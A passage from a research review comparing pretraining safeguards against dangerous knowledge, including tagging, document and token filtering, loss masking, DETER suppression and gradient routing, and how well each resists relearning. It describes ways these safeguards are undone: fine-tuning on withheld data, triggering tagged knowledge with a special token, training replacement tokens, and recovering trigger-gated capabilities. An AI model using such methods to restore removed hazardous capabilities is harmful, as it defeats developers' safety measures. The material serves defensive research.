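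Deleting "good" as well would be worse, since every prompt would then start from the untagged mixture and its 2% prior. A developer who wants to keep the benefit of conditional training has to keep "good" and place it before every prompt. Deleting "bad" stops users from putting the token in a request, but a company can also do this by blocking the token on its own servers. Deletion adds protection only when the weights leave the company, and then anyone who has them can train a replacement token.

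## Testing how much knowledge is left after filtering and after tagging

A replacement token can only bring back knowledge that the weights still hold. Researchers test for this knowledge in five main ways. From weakest to strongest, they ask the model questions as an ordinary user would, add the unwanted tag to the prompt, add worked examples to the prompt, fit a probe to the model's activations, or fine-tune the model on the target domain. Greenblatt and colleagues showed in 2024 that a little fine-tuning can recover a capability that a model has learned to show only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase.

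Finding knowledge with any of these tests is stronger evidence than finding none. If a test draws out a fact that the tester didn't supply, the weights held that fact, unless the model made a lucky guess. A test that draws out nothing may have been too weak.

### What each test can show

Asking a model questions in normal use tests its behaviour, and it can answer wrongly because it doesn't know the answer, because it refuses, or because it continues the prompt as a writer who didn't know the answer would. Developers put "good" in front of a tagged model's prompts to make it avoid flagged text, so they should expect a low score whether or not the model has the knowledge. The label can also change the score by itself, as the web addresses did for the model that Gao and colleagues trained. A low score is better evidence of missing knowledge in a filtered model, because nobody trained it to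 withhold anything.

Adding the unwanted tag gets around this problem, because the model learned the flagged text under that tag. It doesn't help with a filtered model, which has never seen the tag. It can also fail for trivial reasons, such as putting the tag in the wrong place. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, trained chat models to give dangerous answers only when a special token came directly before the answer. When a user typed the token into the question instead, refusals of dangerous questions rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%, so a tester who tried only that would have concluded that the token did nothing.

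Few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples before the test question, doesn't require the tag. Several expert questions and answers make it more likely that the document belongs to the target domain, as hostile sentences did in the mixture formula, so a tagged model should draw more on what it learned from flagged text. The examples also show the model what kind of answer the tester wants. They mustn't contain the answers to the test questions, or the model can copy them.

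Probes bypass the model's output, so they can find information that the model doesn't act on, as they did in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* after fine-tuning destroyed the models' refusals. However, a probe only detects the distinction in its labels, and a model can distinguish harmful requests without having the knowledge to carry them out. Separating neurology from infectious disease, which the filtered models of Rathi and Radford struggled with, is closer to a test of knowledge. The tester still needs a filtered model for comparison, because a probe can partly succeed using vocabulary alone.

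The relearning test counts how much fine-tuning a model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one. Let $\theta^{(n)}$ be the model's weights after fine-tuning on *n* tokens of target text, $\bar\theta$ the weights of the unfiltered model, and $L_F$ the forget loss, which is the prediction error on target text. The count is

$$N(\theta) = \min\{\, n : L_F(\theta^{(n)}) \leq L_F(\bar\theta) \,\}$$

Any model can learn a subject from enough text, so the number of tokens a tagged model needs means little unless it is compared with the number a filtered model needs. The filtered model has to learn the subject more or less from the beginning. If it needed 100,000 tokens and the tagged model needed 1,000, the tagged model was mostly recovering knowledge it already had.

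Testers can also fine-tune the model on text unrelated to the target domain. If knowledge of viruses returns after training on encyclopedia articles about other subjects, it must have been in the weights already.

### Deep Ignorance

The best evidence on document filtering comes from O'Brien and colleagues (ICLR 2026), who trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion were a mixture that included extra science and instruction-following text.

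A large language model extracted 6,178 technical terms for the filter's keyword list from 15,231 papers on weapons-related biology. A small classifier, trained on almost 200,000 labelled documents, reviewed the documents that the list caught. The "strong filter" skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keywords caught. The "weak filter" used the classifier only in the last 50 billion tokens, and another version used it throughout.

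O'Brien and colleagues measured the target knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 four-option questions on dual-use biology that serve as a stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge. Many of the questions can be guessed. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the answers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly. They also made a harder version, in which the model sees only the question and the tester checks to which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability, after adjusting for length.

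| Model | Multiple choice, 868 questions | Answers scored separately, 1,076 questions | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier used throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the tester scored the answers separately, the filtered models did about as well as chance (25%). On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance, probably because they retained some knowledge and some skill at eliminating bad options. General ability hardly changed.

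The gap is modest partly because the unfiltered model didn't know much. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it scored above 50% on the full benchmark, where Llama 3.1, an open model of similar size, scores 72%. A better-trained model would have more knowledge for filtering to remove, but it might also infer more from the remaining text.

They also tested whether the filtered models scored low only because they had little practice with exam questions. They fine-tuned the unfiltered and weak-filter models on 98,764 documents of multiple-choice questions, after removing biology with the keyword filter. Both models gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed near ten. This makes it much more likely that the low score was due to missing knowledge.

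### Filtering against safeguards added after training

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its activations whenever it processes text on the unwanted subject. They also tried a version that trains the model against deliberate disturbances of those activations.

On the weaker tests, neither circuit breaking nor filtering was clearly better. Circuit breaking gave lower scores on multiple choice and when the prompt contained 16 worked examples. Filtering gave lower scores when the tester scored each answer separately, and on average it was more resistant to an automatically optimized string at the start of the prompt.

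When fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text, the circuit-breaking models quickly regained their scores on weapons-related biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Circuit breaking had evidently hidden the knowledge but left it in the weights. A developer who tested the models only with multiple-choice questions, without fine-tuning them first, would have preferred circuit breaking to filtering, even though filtering had kept the knowledge out.

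Next, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the target domain, passing twice through 24,453 papers. The training covered 305 million tokens in 10,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models resisted it better than any others tested, and more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. Researchers had usually been able to undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Filtering resisted every attack best except one that altered the models' internal activations directly, and that exception appeared only on multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this attack improved the models' guessing, because it didn't work when they scored the answers separately.

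The researchers don't claim that 305 million tokens is a lot. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run several thousand at little extra cost. They hope the data will be the bottleneck, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous text might be harder to assemble.

Filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, in a test of 1,000 questions that another language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. They had lost facts but could still understand text about the subject. Circuit breaking impaired this ability as well, and models with both protections resisted attacks best overall. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

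O'Brien and colleagues also tried contradicting flagged facts, which is how Slocum and colleagues implanted false beliefs. They had a language model rewrite the weapons-related papers with false details, and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions but gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suggest that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. If so, a higher score on such a test doesn't always mean that a model knows more.

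### How long relearning takes

Other studies of filtering found very different numbers of tokens needed to relearn the removed knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a corpus and then fine-tuned on research articles from PubMed, a medical database. Their largest filtered model, with 1.03 billion parameters, matched the unfiltered model after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. A model a ninth of its size needed slightly more, 130,000.

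That is about 3,000 times less text than O'Brien and colleagues used. Some of the difference comes from scale, but 100,000 tokens is still only about 0.0005% of the smaller model's pretraining text, compared with 0.055% for the 305 million tokens. Much of the rest probably comes from how relearning was measured. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the loss on medical articles matched, and a model can lower that loss by learning their layout, phrasing and common vocabulary. A novel's length of text can't contain most of the facts of medicine, so the loss can recover while the model still lacks most of that knowledge. This makes 100,000 tokens a poor estimate of how much text it would take to relearn medicine.

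Numbers of fine-tuning steps are even harder to compare, because one step covers 260,000 tokens of target text in the experiment by Shilov and colleagues but only about 30,000 in the one by O'Brien and colleagues.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) compared models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones of the same size on the removed subjects, while the gap on other subjects stayed small. Together with Glarou and Jaggi's counts, this suggests that larger filtered models start further behind but don't necessarily take longer to recover the loss.

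An attacker who has the deleted data can probably undo filtering completely. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested this on models with 3 billion parameters that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The study scored them by the rank correlation between their predictions and laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match. On viral proteins, the filtered model scored 0.116 below the unfiltered one. After the researchers fine-tuned it on the withheld sequences, the gap was no longer measurable. Fine-tuning the filtered model on mixed data without those sequences closed only about half of the gap. This supports the view that filtering protects a model mainly while the missing data is hard to get.

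### What is known about tagged models

No study appears to have compared knowledge of the target domain, by probing or relearning, in matched tagged and filtered models trained from scratch. Sam and colleagues came closest in their timing study, which fitted probes to both kinds of model. But those probes mostly detected the tag, and the tagged models' training data also included rewritten documents that the filtered model's did not.

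O'Brien and colleagues came close to making the missing comparison when they attacked two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on raw web text and the other on filtered text. Fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful requests and replies broke the filtered model almost as easily as the unfiltered one, and worked examples broke it more easily than the unfiltered one. They didn't test the version with warning tags. They measured compliance with harmful requests, so their results don't settle what either model knew.

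Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence on tagged knowledge, although they added tags only after the models' original training. They further trained finished chat models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 papers from the same biology collection, mixed with encyclopedia text. They put the special token before each sentence that scored as hazardous, about 40% of the sentences in the papers. Then they fine-tuned the models on 2,000 dangerous questions with the correct answers after the token, and on 500 of the same questions paired with refusals and no token.

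Without the token, the largest Qwen2.5 model's score on WMDP-Bio fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while its average on general and biological knowledge fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Random guessing would give 25%, so a score of 17.9% is a sign of refusal. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues knew far less but scored about twice as high. When Lee and colleagues removed the answer options and let the model write freely, it refused 87.9% of the dangerous questions and answered 5.3% correctly.

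The model still had the knowledge when the token was present. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers in the fine-tuning data from 30% to 100%. As the share rose, the model answered dangerous questions more accurately when the token was present. Models that were more accurate with the token also tended to be better at refusing dangerous questions without refusing harmless ones about viruses (a correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs). Lee and colleagues present the retained knowledge as an advantage, but it would be a defect in a model meant to lack that knowledge.

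The paper compares its method with unlearning and refusal training, but not with filtering. It assumes that attackers can't get the weights, so it includes no relearning test. It also acknowledges that nobody has tested the method with tags from the start of pretraining.

The relearning count for a model trained with tags from the start is therefore inferred, though the inference is fairly safe. A tagged model trains on as much flagged text as an unfiltered one, so with "bad" in the prompt its forget loss should be about the same, which would make *N* almost zero for anyone who can use the tag. Without the tag, a little fine-tuning should be enough to recover the knowledge, because the model only has to learn to use knowledge it already has in a new context. The false beliefs that survived behind the prefix "DOCTAG" also support this inference.

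Testing how much knowledge each method leaves would take three models of the same size trained on the same corpus, one with standard training, one with filtering and one with tagging. Researchers would need to measure the tagged model's forget loss after "good", after "bad" and with no tag. Relearning would be most informative if they fine-tuned each model on half of the subject's facts and tested it on the other half, because the fine-tuning text couldn't have taught it the tested facts.

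In the table, "measured" means that an experiment tested knowledge of the target domain or something close to it.

| Test | Document or token filtering | Tags from the start of pretraining | Tags added to a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in normal use | Measured: near chance to about 35% on WMDP-Bio (O'Brien and colleagues) | Unknown: Korbak and colleagues measured only behaviour and general ability | Measured: 17.9% on WMDP-Bio, mostly because of refusals (Lee and colleagues) |
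| Unwanted tag in the prompt | Does not apply | Inferred: close to an unfiltered model | Measured: the model gives dangerous answers, more accurately when its training answers were correct |
| Worked examples | Measured: more robust than no filter, less robust than circuit breaking | Inferred: examples should draw out flagged text, more weakly after "good" | Unknown |
| Linear probes | Measured: filtered models recognize unfamiliar text but struggle to tell medical fields apart (Rathi and Radford) | Unknown: existing probes mostly detect the tag | Unknown |
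| Relearning | Measured: resistance over 305 million tokens on exam questions, but only about 100,000 tokens to recover the loss on medical text (Glarou and Jaggi) | Inferred: almost no fine-tuning needed | Inferred: little fine-tuning needed |

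## Masking, removing or reversing the loss on flagged tokens

Tagging trains a model to write flagged text, and filtering keeps the model from reading it. Loss masking falls between the two, because the model reads the flagged tokens but gets no practice at producing them. Give each token a weight $m_t$, which is 0 for flagged tokens and 1 for all others. The masked loss is

$$L_{\text{masked}}(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

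Developers already use masks like this when they fine-tune chat models. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the loss covers only the assistant's reply. The user's message has a loss weight of zero, but it still affects the model's predictions and the updates to the model's parameters.

### What a masked model learns

Suppose that half of the texts containing "She missed work because of" continue with a flagged word, such as "bronchitis", and half with an unflagged word, such as "snow". Only the second half adds anything to the loss at that point. An ideal masked model therefore matches the proportions of the second half, and gives "snow" twice its true probability. For any text so far *s* and next token *v*, it learns

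$$\pi(v \mid s) = q(v \mid s, \text{next token unflagged})$$

where *q* is the true distribution of the corpus. This is close to what conditional training teaches after the "good" tag, except that the masked model learns no second distribution after "bad". Where the next word is always flagged, the loss puts no constraint on the prediction, and the model extrapolates from other contexts.

The mask has no effect on the other role of a flagged token, as context for later words. Take the sentence "The botulism outbreak closed the cannery for a month", with "botulism outbreak" flagged. The model isn't trained to predict "botulism", but it is trained to predict "cannery", which is easier for a model that associates botulism with canned food. If $h_s$ is the model's internal activation at a flagged position *s*, the training signal that reaches it is

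$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{masked}}}{\partial h_s} = -\sum_{t > s} m_t \, \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})}{\partial h_s}$$

This is zero only if every later token is flagged or the flagged word doesn't help predict any of them. Neither is likely in ordinary text, so the model gradually learns what flagged words imply about the words around them.

Removal prevents this by replacing each flagged token with the same placeholder, as well as masking the loss there. The placeholder hides what closed the cannery, so the model can't connect the closure with the word "botulism". The model could still learn to associate the placeholder with cannery closures, and it has to process sentences with missing words.

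*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) gives some evidence that a token's role as context matters. The study trained models on text with noisy tokens at known positions, and masking the loss on those tokens undid none of the damage. The masked model was slightly worse than the unmasked one with the GPT-2 architecture and matched it with a second architecture. The paper's explanation is that predictable errors do more harm when the model reads them than when it learns to predict them. The experiment tested noise rather than knowledge, but in both cases the model still reads the masked tokens as context.

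A developer can also mask the loss on a tag but not on the text after it. The model then learns to respond to the tag without learning to write it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compared two models trained with a made-up quarantine token, identical except that one had the loss on the token masked. After fine-tuning on risky advice, that model behaved markedly more safely in normal use. The paper doesn't establish why.

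### Medicine as a test case

Rathi and Radford ran the main comparison of masking and removal. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in, trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping everything else, including biology. Their definition of medicine covered symptoms, treatments, physiology, virology and medical genetics, but left out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy.

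A classifier that flags single tokens needs context from both sides of each token, since a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or to computer security. The researchers first labelled a sample of text with a sparse autoencoder. They flagged a token if it strongly activated at least two of about 600 medical features, then extended the flag to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that the labels could cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They then used these labels to train a classifier that takes less compute to run. It uses the activations of two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left.

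Only about 23% of the documents in their corpus, a collection of educational web pages, contained no medical tokens at all. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore removes roughly as much harmless text as medical text and still misses the medical sentences in the documents it keeps. When they varied the filtering threshold for 521-million-parameter models, token filtering could match document filtering's loss on medical text while keeping the loss on biology lower.

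They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, each on the amount of text that scaling research recommends for its size. To compare treatments across sizes, they calculated a slowdown, $C_f / C_b$, where $C_f$ is the computation used to train the filtered model and $C_b$ is the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. Both figures grew with model size.

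Under that recipe, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. With a 30-fold slowdown, the largest document-filtered model therefore matches an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to only about 20 million parameters, though this figure is extrapolated below the smallest model in the comparison.

Rathi and Radford point out that prediction loss is a biased measure here because masking acts directly on it. A masked model could predict medical words badly and still understand them. So they also fine-tuned the largest models to answer questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores in other subjects stayed about the same, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering. On open-ended health questions, token filtering made answers about four times less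 likely to be relevant or coherent. The paper reports a tenfold fall in correct answers in one place and a fall of up to twentyfold in another.

When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model gave contaminated food as the cause, the masked model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the removal model wrote about cell division. When asked to tell a cold from Covid, the masked model associated Covid with temperatures below freezing, then correctly identified it as a virus. The removal model described both as a lack of heat. These are single samples, so they are weak evidence. Still, the masked model's answer on Covid is the kind of partial knowledge a model could pick up from words it reads but is never trained to predict.

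Relearning gives firmer evidence. The researchers fine-tuned each of the largest models on medical articles until its loss matched the unfiltered model's. For comparison, they included an unfiltered model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a finished model's activations on unwanted text towards a random direction.

| Treatment | Fine-tuning text needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
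| RMU after training | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering by loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering by removal | 13 |

Removal withstood fine-tuning about four times longer than masking, as expected if the masked model had already learned something about medical words from their context. Masking still did better than document filtering because it acts on medical passages in documents that the filter keeps. RMU failed fastest, although its loss on medical text before fine-tuning was three times higher than the removal model's, so a high initial loss was a poor guide to how long a treatment would last.

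### Refusing without knowing the subject

Developers who remove a subject may still want the model to refuse questions about it politely. Many researchers expected filtering to make this harder, since a model has to recognize a request before refusing it. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their largest chat models to refuse consumer health questions and answer ordinary instructions normally. They evaluated the models on new questions of both kinds and repeated the training with three random seeds.

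| Pretraining | Refusals of new health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline | Baseline |
| Token removal | About twice the baseline | No notable increase |
| Token masking | Slightly below the baseline | No notable increase |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more often than ordinary requests | Far too many |

Token filtering therefore makes refusal easier when the flagged tokens are removed. With masking, the model did about as well as the baseline, which had trained on everything. In a second version of the test, where the models refused by producing a single special token, removal again did much better than the baseline, masking matched the baseline, and document filtering did slightly worse.

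In the toxicity studies by Longpre et al., Li et al. and Maini et al., by contrast, filtering left models worse at recognizing toxic text, harder to steer or slightly more willing to help with harmful requests. Rathi and Radford don't think these results conflict with theirs, because their removal model could refuse a medical question just by detecting unfamiliar words, and insults contain few of those. This would also explain why masking did worse than removal, since a masked model has read all the medical words and they are familiar to it.

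If this account is right, a filtered model might try to answer a dangerous request phrased in everyday words, because the request wouldn't look unfamiliar. The test couldn't reveal this weakness because consumer health questions are full of medical vocabulary. Refusal based on unfamiliarity is also crude. The token-filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to make them answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other.

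### Understanding without generating

Masking has an advantage over removal for a subject such as abuse, which a model needs to see examples of to recognize. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) built a method called SLUNG, for "selective loss", on this idea. Like tagging, it is meant to let a model learn from bad text without imitating it. But they object to control tokens because a tagged model does learn to generate the bad text, and an attacker with the weights could manipulate the tags.

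Their loss gives each flagged token its own function *f*:

$$L(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \Big[ m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + (1 - m_t)\, f_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \Big]$$

Setting *f* to zero gives the masked loss. Setting it to log(1 − *p*) gives the unlikelihood term that Korbak and colleagues tested, which pushes the token's probability down. In both versions the flagged tokens stay in the context.

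Wang and colleagues tested loss masking and unlikelihood training on OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had already filtered toxic text from its corpus. They took a checkpoint from shortly before the end of pretraining and repeated training on the last 4 billion tokens, replacing about 5% of them with Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter. A classifier scored every Reddit sentence for toxicity. The masked version ignored the loss on sentences that were possibly or definitely toxic. The unlikelihood version penalized only the definitely toxic ones, because penalizing possibly toxic sentences made the model worse at writing normal text.

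To measure generation, they had each model continue 2,000 prompts and scored the continuations for toxicity. To measure understanding, they fitted linear probes to separate toxic from harmless comments in a different dataset. The model trained normally on the Reddit text wrote by far the most toxic continuations. The original OLMo's continuations were the least toxic, but it was the worst at recognizing toxicity, and training it on only the harmless Reddit sentences didn't help with that. Both selective-loss models recognized toxicity better than even the model trained normally on the toxic text, and their continuations were much less toxic. The pattern held after they fine-tuned all the models to follow instructions.

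These probes are better evidence than the ones Sam and colleagues fitted to models with warning tags, because the masked loss never trains the model to output a toxicity label. The improvement must come from reading the toxic sentences to predict the harmless ones around them. In shorter runs, however, toxic output from the masked models still rose with the number of toxic tokens, which went up to 320 million, though much more slowly than with normal training. The unlikelihood model also became worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, apparently because the penalty pushed it away from the site's whole style.

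In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on statements about fictitious authors and flagged only the authors' names. They then asked it about the authors by name and had another model judge the answers.

| Training | Answers that contain a name | Fully correct answers | At least partly correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Normal loss | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
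| Masked names | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood on names | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untrained model often repeated a name from the question, but the masked model almost never did. When asked what Roshni Rahman is best known for, the masked model began with "She". This fits the formula for an ideal masked model, since such sentences often start with a pronoun, which isn't flagged. The masked model had also learned most of what the normally trained model had learned about the authors, even though it was never trained to produce their names.

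Wang and colleagues wanted this result because their concern was copyrighted text. For a developer who wants the model to know nothing about these authors, the mask would fail completely, because the facts were in unflagged words and the model could still see the names as context and link the facts to them. A mask can keep a model ignorant of a subject only if the flags also cover the words that carry the facts, which is why Rathi and Radford flagged entire phrases. Even then, the relearning results suggest that some knowledge remains.

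Wang and colleagues describe their models as unable to generate the flagged text, but their experiments show only that the models rarely do so when given ordinary prompts. They didn't try jailbreaks or fine-tuning meant to bring the flagged text back, and they added toxic text only at the end of pretraining. They hope later work will train a model this way from the start and test its resistance to jailbreaks.

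### Training against the removed text

Filtering gives a model no instructions about the missing subject, so its behaviour there is a side effect of whatever else it read. Glarou and Jaggi, whose counts for relearning after filtering appeared in the previous section, found a use for the deleted documents. Their method, DETER, pretrains on the filtered corpus and every so often takes a step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the documents that the filter removed. If $\theta_t$ is the model's weights after *t* steps of pretraining, a suppression step is

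$$\theta^{(s+1)} = \text{Update}\big(\theta^{(s)},\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_F(\theta^{(s)});\, c\,\eta_t\big), \qquad \theta^{(0)} = \theta_t$$

Update is one ordinary training step, $\eta_t$ is the current learning rate, and *c* is a multiplier that sets the strength of suppression. $\mathcal{L}_F$ is the negative of the usual loss on a batch of removed documents, so lowering $\mathcal{L}_F$ raises the usual loss. In the main experiments, one such step followed every 50 normal steps, with *c* set to 5, or 3 for the largest model. These extra steps added about 2% to the computation.

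The filter and the suppression steps used different thresholds. The filter removed a fifth of the corpus to catch 99% of medical documents, although more than half of what it removed wasn't medical. The suppression steps used only the most clearly medical documents, 5% of the corpus, because any harmless document among them would train the model against something useful.

Gradient ascent has a reputation for badly damaging models when developers apply it after training, but during pretraining the normal steps between ascent steps repair most of the damage. Glarou and Jaggi tried six gentler objectives, including one that stops pushing a token's probability down once the token is no more likely than a random guess, and plain ascent gave the best trade-off. Training programs keep running averages of past gradients, and when normal and suppression steps shared these averages, the damage to biology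 was many times greater. Nearly all the extra damage to medicine disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

They used the same architecture and medical stand-in as Rathi and Radford, at four model sizes. The table gives their relearning counts on PubMed articles, relative to document filtering.

| Parameters | Token removal | RMU after filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
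| 224 million | 1.5 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 1.5 | 1.4 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 2.2 | 1.5 | 20.4 |

Token removal does much worse in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments than in Rathi and Radford's, where it held out nearly nine times longer than document filtering. Rathi and Radford's largest model was bigger, but the document filters also differed. Glarou and Jaggi set theirs to catch almost every medical document, which leaves less for a token filter to improve on.

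The suppression had to come during pretraining. When Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent on the same documents to a finished filtered model with 521 million parameters, relearning took only 1.06 times as long as after filtering alone. Starting partway through pretraining gave the most resistance. In a model of the same size, starting at 60% made relearning take 16 times as long as after filtering alone. Rathi and Radford, by contrast, found that masking became about ten times less effective when they delayed it by 40% of training. A model masked late has already learned the medicine, whereas Glarou and Jaggi filtered throughout. They suggest that early in training a model hasn't yet separated medicine from related subjects, so pushing against one disturbs the others. But at 521 million parameters, starting late raised the loss on biology questions by 1.02, compared with 0.70 for starting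 at once, and they expect larger models to favour an early start.

Performance on biology fell in every version. At the smallest size, DETER raised the loss on biology exam answers by 1.01 compared with an unfiltered model, about twice the increase from filtering alone. At the largest size, it raised the loss by 0.59, more than filtering (0.44) but less than token removal (1.01). The loss on medical answers rose by 4.09 at that size. The smaller increase in biology loss at the largest size may partly come from the lower suppression strength used there. Biology papers closest to medicine, in fields such as immunology, were affected most.

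The twentyfold figure reflects how hard the DETER model is to retrain as well as how little medicine it knows, so it doesn't show that the model knows far less than a filtered one. Both models trained normally on the same filtered corpus, so the filtered model had no medical documents to learn from that the DETER model lacked. On PubMed text, filtering raised the largest model's loss by 0.21, while DETER raised it by 8.04, which means that the average probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 3,000. Missing information can't account for that gap. DETER trained the model to avoid medical text, and fine-tuning has to undo the avoidance before it can teach any medicine. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the methods differ in the knowledge that remains or only in how the model organizes it.

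Suppression without a filter made relearning harder in the smallest model, but with a worse trade-off against general ability. Glarou and Jaggi point out that a larger model trained on medical text with occasional steps against it might have room to keep the knowledge and suppress its use. That would put it in much the same position as a tagged model.

The largest DETER model recovered its loss on medical articles after only 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, about 20 novels' worth, or 0.01% of its pretraining text. On medical exam questions, it stayed ahead of the filtered model to the end of a longer attack of 16 million tokens, but by then the model trained with token removal had caught up with it. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model once, used a single subject, and attacked the models only by fine-tuning on PubMed. They haven't tried combining suppression with token removal, which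 is the obvious next experiment.

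## Gradient routing, which confines flagged knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Tagging lets a model learn flagged text, but the developers can't remove that knowledge later because they don't know which weights hold it. Gradient routing also lets the model learn flagged text, but the developers decide in advance which weights may hold the knowledge, and they set those weights to zero after training.

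In the toy model of the statement about drug B, ordinary training on tagged text raised the shared weight *w* along with the tag's weight *u*, so the model still rated the statement as likely without the tag. Under gradient routing, a flagged statement changes only *u*, which rises to 4 while *w* stays at 0, and the model gives the statement a probability of 0.98, as before. When the developers set *u* to zero, the probability falls back to 0.5, its value before training. The input that used to signal the tag now means that the reserved weight is switched on. The developers control that setting, and a user can't change it with a cleverly chosen prompt.

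In real networks, the other weights use the output of the reserved ones and can come to depend on it, so deleting the reserved weights may damage the whole model. To prevent this, developers train on part of the clean text with the reserved weights switched off.

### The first version

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the general method. Training programs compute the gradient by starting from the loss and working backwards through every intermediate value in the network, a procedure called backpropagation. Cloud and colleagues multiply each link in that backward pass by a number that depends on the training example:

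$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial a} = \sum_{b} \alpha_{(a,b)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial b}\, \frac{\partial b}{\partial a}$$

Here *a* is an intermediate value, *b* runs over the values that the network computes directly from *a*, and the tilde marks the altered derivative. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. A link with an α of 0 passes no learning signal. The α values don't change the model's predictions on the example, because they are used only to compute derivatives.

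To remove a subject, they used three steps:

1. Expand: add extra units to some layers of an untrained network.
2. Route: train on everything, but on flagged tokens lower the learning rate of the original units in those layers, in some cases below zero.
3. Ablate: delete the extra units, then fine-tune very briefly on unflagged text to repair the damage.

One test of gradient routing used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When all of those stories were flagged, a model trained without them best resisted relearning the topic from fine-tuning on 64 of them. When some were not flagged, gradient routing removed more knowledge of the topic than filtering did. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the remaining stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

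### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues use an effect they call absorption to explain why routing could beat filtering when both methods use the same flags. Training on flagged text first builds useful features in the reserved weights. The model then uses those features on related text that nobody flagged, so it already predicts that text well, and training on it does little to build the same features elsewhere.

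The toy model gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose the classifier misses a statement about drug B, so that training on it updates both weights. Each weight moves in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives to the statement. At the start of training, 1 − *p* is 0.5. Once flagged statements have raised *u* to 4, it is 0.018, so the missed statement moves *w* about 28 times less. This works only if the reserved weight is switched on while the model reads the missed statement. Cloud and colleagues saw no absorption with DEMix, an older method that gives each kind of text its own sub-network and runs only one at a time, so the unflagged stories about forests trained the main sub-network while the other one was switched off.

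They found signs of absorption in other models. In one with 303 million parameters, they routed the learning signal for a single token, "California", into one dimension of the network's activations. After training, that dimension was also linked to Oregon, Texas, Sacramento and other words they had never routed.

Their attempt to remove virology from a model with 700 million parameters was less convincing. They routed 20 tokens, among them "virus", "vaccine" and "DNA". Deleting the reserved units raised the loss by 1.69 on weapons-related biology papers but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion damaged the whole model. They repaired it with 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text and then retrained it on two of the biology papers. The loss was then 0.18 higher than before deletion on biology and 0.03 higher on web text, so the model had evidently lost some of its knowledge of biology,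 but not much.

### Selective Gradient Masking

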